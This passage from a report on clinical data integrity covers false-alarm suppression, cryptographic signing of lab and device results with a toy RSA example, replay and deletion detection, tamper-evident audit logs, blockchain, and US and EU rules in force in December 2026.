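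On the wards, the pressure is usually to silence alarms. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a study in which 86% of 2,942 intensive-care alarms were false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, warn that staff may miss a life-threatening event among so many alarms. A check that suppresses implausible alarms therefore has benefits, but it can also suppress true ones. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports on a 2015 competition to reduce false heart-rhythm alarms. The winning programs removed 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones. When allowed to wait for another 30 seconds of data, they removed 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the true ones.

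Suppressing false alarms also gives an attacker a way to silence real ones. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins found that requiring the ECG and oximeter to agree cut alarms on normal recordings from 15% to 3.7%. But an attacker who controlled only the oximeter could then suppress genuine ECG alarms, and replaying that one signal silenced 38% of them. If the two signals disagree, the monitor should prompt a nurse to check the patient instead of staying silent.

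The readings most likely to fail a plausibility check often come from the sickest patients, because severe illness produces abnormal values and sudden changes. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained another program to classify unusual recordings as attacks, sensor faults or real emergencies. It recognised attacks very well, but of 92 windows from real emergencies, it labelled 71 as attacks and 19 as faults, and got only two right. A hospital that ignored readings labelled as attacks or faults would have ignored nearly all of these emergency windows.

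Fixed limits can also reject true values. Researchers often remove children's weights and heights that the World Health Organization's limits class as biologically implausible. *Validity of the WHO cutoffs for biologically implausible values* (2015) examined US survey data in which staff had verified extreme measurements when they took them. Of 186 children whose weight or body mass index exceeded the upper limits, all but one also had unusually large arms and waists, so the weights were very probably right. In *The prevalence and validity of high, biologically implausible values*, Freedman, Lawman and colleagues (2016) found that, among 8.8 million young children, most of those flagged for a high weight or body mass index at one visit were flagged again at a later one.

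Doctors calculate many drug doses for children from the child's weight. Software that accepts every weight could pass on a typing error and recommend far too much of a drug. Replacing unusual weights with more typical ones is also risky, because the software could then recommend too little for a child who really is heavy. Staff can check an unusual weight in a minute by weighing the child again.

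## Proving where data came from

A potassium result of 4.1 millimoles per litre is normal, so a plausibility check will probably accept it even if the laboratory measured 6.8. To detect the change, the receiving system needs evidence of what the laboratory sent. Cryptography can supply that evidence, because only the holder of a secret key can carry out certain calculations. It can't show, however, that the laboratory's measurement was right.

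### From certificate to accepted result

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers, separates proving a machine's identity from proving that information came from that machine unaltered. A laboratory system that does both goes through these steps:

1. It creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it shares. The hospital's certificate authority, a server that vouches for machines, issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the laboratory.
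2. It connects to the patient record. Each side shows its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, and they encrypt the connection.
3. It adds the current time and a serial number to the potassium result.
4. It calculates a code from the whole message and a key, and attaches the code.
5. The record system checks the certificate, the code, the time and the serial number, and stores the result only if all four are in order.

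The code in step 4 can be a digital signature or a message authentication code (MAC). A MAC is fast, but both sides use the same secret key, so either could have produced the code and it can't settle a later dispute between them. For a signature, the laboratory uses its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, even years later.

Encrypted connections already apply message authentication codes to everything they carry, but that protection ends when the message leaves the connection. A digital signature can stay with the result.

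Certificates can prove where data came from only if they are issued to the right devices. CISA's *Philips Patient Monitoring Devices (Update C)* relays the manufacturer's advice to run the service that enrols new monitors only while staff are adding one, and to use a random password each time.

The FDA warns that if a receiver recognises a device only by the way it communicates, an intruder can study that behaviour and imitate it. McAfee did this with a small computer, which a central station accepted as a patient's monitor.

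### When 6.8 becomes 4.1

Small numbers can show how a signature works. In RSA, a common signature method, suppose the laboratory's public key is the pair 77 and 17, and its private key is 53. It writes the potassium result of 6.8 as 68 and calculates the signature

68^53 mod 77 = 52

where "mod 77" means the remainder after division by 77. It sends 68 and 52. The receiver uses the public key to calculate

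52^17 mod 77 = 68

which matches the result, so the check passes. If an intruder changes 68 to 41 on the way, the signature still gives 68 and the check fails. The correct signature for 41 is 6, but calculating it takes the private key.

If someone changes the result to 4.1 inside the laboratory's system before the system signs it, the system will calculate the signature 6 for the altered result. The receiver then finds that 6^17 mod 77 = 41, so the check passes.

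The factors of 77 are 7 and 11, and (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The two keys undo each other because their product, 17 × 53 = 901, is one more than a multiple of 60. Anyone can factor 77 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long. Real systems also sign a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole message. The signature then covers the patient's name, the unit and the time, so an intruder can't attach one patient's genuine 4.1 to another patient.

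The table shows what happens if the laboratory's system signs each result when staff release it.

| How the false 4.1 gets in | Signature check | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed between the analyser and the laboratory's system | Passes | A signature made by the analyser |
| Changed in the laboratory's system before release | Passes | The analyser's stored result, or a second sample |
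| Changed on the network after release | Fails | The signature |
| A genuine 4.1 from last week, sent again | Passes | The signed time and serial number |
| Changed in the patient record after the check | Passed earlier | Checking the stored signature again |

The earlier a system signs data, the more changes the signature exposes. The 2023 attack on a Siemens analyser changed an HbA1c result before it reached the laboratory's system, so only a signature from the analyser would have exposed it. But laboratory staff sometimes have to correct a result, which also invalidates the analyser's signature, so the laboratory would have to sign the corrected version and keep the original with it.

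A digital signature does not help if the sample came from the wrong patient. The FDA notes that cryptographic schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity", so it also recommends checking that values fall within safe limits.

A stolen key defeats the check. The FDA advises manufacturers to design their systems so that taking over one device does not reveal the keys of others, and never to derive a key from the device's serial number, because a patient might read it out during a recall.

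### Old results and missing results

To stop replay, the receiver can keep the serial number n of the last message it accepted and apply two conditions to the next:

serial number > n, and current time − signed time ≤ limit

A time limit of a few seconds suits a heart monitor. Laboratory results can be late for innocent reasons, so for them the receiver relies mainly on the serial number. A receiver can also send a random number, called a nonce, and require the device to include it in a signed reply. An old reply will contain the wrong number. The FDA recommends such measures for critical communications, including commands that could harm the patient.

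A signed timestamp would expose an old heartbeat recording replayed on the network, which plausibility checks usually miss. It would not help if the attacker controlled the monitor and could sign the old recording with a new timestamp.

Rejecting the altered 4.1 doesn't recover the true 6.8, and an intruder who can't forge a result can still damage or delete one. Serial numbers also help detect deletions, because if message 1043 arrives straight after 1041, then 1042 is missing. In either case, the software should alert the laboratory and the ward, who can confirm the correct result by telephone.

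### When the integration engine changes a signed message

Changing a single character of a signed message invalidates its signature. If the integration engine recodes or converts the message, a genuine result therefore fails the check just as a falsified one would.

One solution is to send the original signed message along with the converted one. The record system checks the signature on the original and compares the two versions. If someone who controls the engine has changed 6.8 to 4.1, the two won't match. However, the record system then has to be able to read the laboratory's format, which the hospital bought the engine to avoid. It could compare only the most important fields, such as the patient, test, value, unit and time.

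Alternatively, the engine can check the laboratory's signature, convert the message, sign the new version with its own key and record what it changed. This is easier for the receiver, but the receiver must trust the engine. An intruder who controls the engine can change the potassium value and produce a valid signature for it.

A hospital can combine the two by letting the engine re-sign messages for daily use and storing the originals where the engine can't alter them. A separate program then compares the important fields in both versions. Even an hourly comparison would prevent an intruder from falsifying results unnoticed for months.

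FHIR complicates signing because two systems can write the same result with its fields in a different order, and a server may add details when it saves the result. The sender and receiver have to agree on an exact form before signing. If they don't, sound results will fail the check, and staff will learn to ignore the failures.

### Provenance in FHIR, images and connected devices

FHIR has a standard format for recording such steps, called the Provenance resource. For the converted potassium result, it could hold:

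- the result it refers to;
- who or what acted, here the integration engine, and on whose behalf;
- what it did, and when;
- the original message from which it made the new one;
- a digital signature, which is optional.

A CDS rule could use this record to decide how far to trust a value. For example, it might use a potassium result that traces back to the laboratory but mark one with no known origin as unconfirmed. The acting party can also be software, so a Provenance record could preserve the kind of label that helped the London patient trace a false diabetes diagnosis to an AI tool.

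If a Provenance record is unsigned, anyone who can write a false potassium result can probably write a false origin for it too. The core data set for exchanging records in the United States includes the author's organisation and the time of writing. These details help staff see where a result came from but do little to expose a forgery.

A signature inside a DICOM image file lists the parts of the file it covers, so a scanner can sign the image when it creates it, and a radiologist can sign it after approving it. Mirsky's team added tumours to scans and removed them from others while the images were in transit. A scanner's signature would have exposed these changes, however realistic they looked.

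Archives sometimes compress images or correct patients' names, which can break a signature just as an integration engine does. A more basic weakness is that an intruder can delete the signature. The receiver therefore has to reject unsigned images, which a hospital can require only once all its scanners can sign.

IEEE 11073 is a family of standards for connected medical devices. Much of it defines what data means rather than how to secure it, giving each measurement a code and a unit so that a receiver can identify a number as a pulse rate from an oximeter. A newer part, Service-oriented Device Connectivity, covers equipment around a hospital bed and uses encrypted connections in which both devices present certificates. The main standard for personal devices, such as glucose meters, relies on the underlying connection, often Bluetooth, for security. Both approaches protect only the connection,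 so a reading passed on to the patient record needs a signature or another protected connection.

### How much this costs, and how many use it

Computing power is rarely the obstacle. An ordinary computer can make thousands of signatures a second, and the Turkish laboratory with 270,000 tests a month would need about six a minute. A continuous signal is a little more demanding. An ECG lead sampled 250 times a second, at two bytes per sample, produces 500 bytes a second. Signing each second of data with a modern 64-byte signature adds about 13% to the data, and a 16-byte MAC adds about 3%.

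The larger burden is managing keys on thousands of devices for years. Someone has to issue certificates, renew them before they expire and revoke them when a device is lost. German researchers found that the Philips monitors and their central stations did not properly check whether a certificate had been revoked, so a hospital's other equipment might have gone on accepting a stolen monitor's certificate after the hospital cancelled it. CISA published the flaw in September 2020. Philips added the check to its central stations in 2023 and planned to finish the bedside monitors in the third quarter of 2024, four years after publication.

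The researchers also found that the central station's software did not sufficiently verify who was connecting to it. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws. The case shows that a product can have certificates and still fail to check them. The FDA warns that several commercial products with cryptographic protection had exploitable flaws because of faulty configuration or programming.

The evidence on adoption is weak, and most of it is discouraging. In the October 2025 internet scan, almost no HL7 version 2 endpoints and only a minority of FHIR endpoints used encryption, though hospitals' internal connections may be better or worse. For signed images, the best evidence is still that Mirsky's team had never seen a hospital archive use them.

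### Logs that reveal later changes

A signature shows whether a result has changed, but an administrator could delete the result and its signature together. An audit log records who added, changed or deleted what, and when. The log is of little use if the same administrator can edit it.

*A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop* (Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues, 2016) describes a log that reveals such edits. For each entry D_i, written at time t_i, the database calculates a "witness".

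w_i = H(w_(i−1) ‖ D_i ‖ t_i ‖ r_i)

H is a hash function, ‖ joins the pieces end to end, and r_i is a secret random number. Each witness depends on the one before, so if someone changes entry 50 in a log of 1,000, witness 50 and the 950 after it no longer match the log.

An administrator could recalculate all of them if the formula used only public information, so it also uses secret numbers. These come from a generator whose starting value only an independent third party knows, and the database must use each number without showing it to the administrator.

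To check the log, the third party starts from a trusted backup, repeats every logged change and recalculates the witnesses. The first mismatch shows where the tampering began. The third party also compares the rebuilt database with the current one, which exposes changes made to the files without using the database software.

A hospital using this design needs modified database software and a third party independent of everyone who supplies data. Kieseberg and colleagues outline a way to avoid the modification for commercial databases whose code is secret. The design also detects tampering only when somebody runs the check, and by then a doctor may have acted on the false value.

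This kind of log is most useful after harm has occurred. Kieseberg and colleagues had in mind a doctor who alters the record to hide a mistake, and a doctor who is blamed for following a computer's bad advice. Such a log could also have helped at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where investigators could not learn why someone had silenced a lead-test reminder because the log of rule changes was faulty.

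The design relies on doctors entering correct data. If a surgeon falsely records dialysis, the log keeps the entry with the surgeon's name and the time, which makes it harder to deny later. A person still has to compare the entry with the dialysis unit's records, as the German auditors do.

### What a blockchain would add

A blockchain is also a chain of hashed entries, but several organisations keep copies and follow a shared procedure for adding new ones. Someone would have to alter most of the copies to rewrite an old entry, so the organisations don't have to trust any single third party.

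*Ensuring data integrity of healthcare information in the era of digital health* (Zarour, Alenezi and colleagues, 2021) recommends blockchain as the top priority for protecting health data in Saudi Arabia. It reviews 20 studies and ranks protection methods with a fuzzy analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgements about pairs of options into scores. The ranking therefore reflects those judgements rather than how many false entries each method prevented in working hospitals. Several of the blockchain studies in the review propose a design or discuss how hospitals might use one.

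The review's argument for urgency is also weaker than it looks, because it relies mainly on data breaches, such as the theft of 25 million patients' records from a billing company, and a blockchain doesn't stop theft. If the blockchain held the records, the extra copies would give thieves more places to steal from, and patients would have trouble getting anything deleted. Many designs therefore keep the records in ordinary databases and put only their hashes on the chain. The hashes can reveal that a record was changed but can't restore the original.

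Estonia is the usual example of a country that protects health records with a blockchain. Its system, from the company Guardtime, links hashes of records and logs so that later changes can be detected. This is a real use of the idea, but it is more like Kieseberg's log than the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

For data that stay within one hospital, signatures and a protected log give most of the benefit of a blockchain and are simpler. A blockchain makes more sense when several organisations need a shared history and don't trust anyone to keep it. Organ allocation doesn't fit that case well, since Eurotransplant already keeps the central list. The dispute in Göttingen was about whether the hospital had reported the truth, and a blockchain would have stored its false dialysis entries just as it stored any others.

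### Devices that cannot prove their identity

Many older monitors and analysers cannot store a key or encrypt a connection, and hospitals may use them for another ten years. Hospitals usually protect these devices by putting them on a separate network. According to CISA, Philips requires hospitals to isolate its monitoring network, physically or through network settings, and recommends a firewall that allows only necessary traffic between listed addresses.

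Isolation removes the easiest routes. With it, an intruder who takes over a lobby check-in kiosk can't reach the monitors directly. But it has several limits:

- Everything inside the isolated network still trusts everything else. One infected monitor can send false readings in the name of the others, unless the hospital separates individual devices too.
- Someone in the building can plug into the network. Mirsky's team needed 30 seconds to attach a device to a CT scanner's connection.
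- An address is not proof of identity, because another computer can use it.
- Readings have to leave the network to reach a CDS system, so there is always at least one opening.

Complete isolation would close that opening, but it would also end the feed. Contec's patch did this when it removed its monitor's networking.

A gateway is a better compromise. This small computer sits beside the old device, receives the unprotected reading over a short cable, signs it and sends it on. The signature proves that the reading passed through the gateway at bed 12, but not that the monitor produced it, so staff still have to control who can reach the cable. Neither a gateway nor isolation protects against interference at the sensor.

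Manufacturers eventually stop issuing security updates for old devices. The FDA recommends that they agree in advance how to hand the growing risk over to the hospital, which at least lets the hospital know when to budget for a replacement.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Four sets of rules bear on these defences, three in the United States and one in the European Union.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover the input feed? |
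| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 524B | Makers of new devices that can connect to the internet | In force | The device's own data and connections |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Current version in force, revision delayed | Yes, but with a choice of methods |
| Source information for decision support | Makers of certified record software | Repeal final but not yet in effect | No, it describes the tool |
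| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Not yet applicable | Only the system's resistance to bad inputs |

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required a manufacturer seeking permission to sell a "cyber device" to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The manufacturer must also provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates. A cyber device must have the "ability to connect to the internet", and the FDA counts any device with Bluetooth or a USB port as having it.

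The FDA's guidance mentions signatures and nonces, but the law does not. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may choose another approach. It still matters in practice because the FDA decides whether the device is secure enough to sell. In one of the guidance's examples, software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a new threat. If the maker can't supply adequate evidence of safety, the FDA would probably refuse it. The current version dates from 3 February 2026, and according to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, the revisions included aligning it with a new rule on quality management.

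Section 524B has two large gaps. It applies when a manufacturer submits a device for authorisation, so a monitor sold in 2015 can stay on the ward unchanged. It also doesn't cover most integration engines, because US law generally doesn't treat software that only stores, transfers or converts results as a medical device.

The HIPAA Security Rule covers part of that gap because it applies to hospitals and to electronic patient data on any system they run. It requires them to protect records from improper alteration, keep audit logs and verify who is seeking access. But it classes encryption and integrity checks during transmission as "addressable", meaning a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why.

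A stricter revision, published as a proposal on 6 January 2025, would expand the encryption requirements and require multi-factor authentication and network maps, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA security rule update delayed until 2027*. The US health department estimated that the whole package would cost about $9 billion in the first year. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has reclassified the revision as a "long-term action" and moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. That date is a projection, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) points out, and the department could still change the revision's contents.

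The department did finalise a HIPAA rule in November 2026, but it changes the separate Privacy Rule. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) says the changes aim to improve coordination of care and strengthen patients' rights over their own information.

The US rules on source information cover the predictive tool (f in the earlier notation), not the provenance of the patient data fed into it. Since January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. These attributes could help a doctor spot a conflict of interest like Practice Fusion's, but not a false potassium result.

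A deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 will soon remove even these attributes, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected saving from the whole rule, which also drops 14 certification criteria, at $1.55 billion. The rule was published on 28 October 2026. According to its text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), it takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Users will lose information about their tools but no protection from the feed, because the attributes never provided any.

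Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the attacks themselves. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A provider could meet this duty partly by checking signatures on incoming data, but the Article doesn't require the laboratory to sign the data.

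The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the political agreement in May kept them there.

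A sepsis model that reaches the market before August 2028 will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, which may apply to some public hospitals.

The duties for medical devices could also shrink. The Commission can limit parts of the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

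Article 26 of the AI Act places one duty on the hospital that directly concerns the feed. An organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That wording fits the case of a model used on the wrong kind of patient better than that of a forged laboratory message. The duty follows the same delayed timetable.

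These security rules mostly don't cover authorised insiders. A surgeon who enters false dialysis data under their own name is unlikely to count as an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15, and the surgeon's device, login and signature would all be genuine. Laws against the false entry itself apply instead, such as the offence Germany created in 2013 and the false-statement law behind the charges in Houston.
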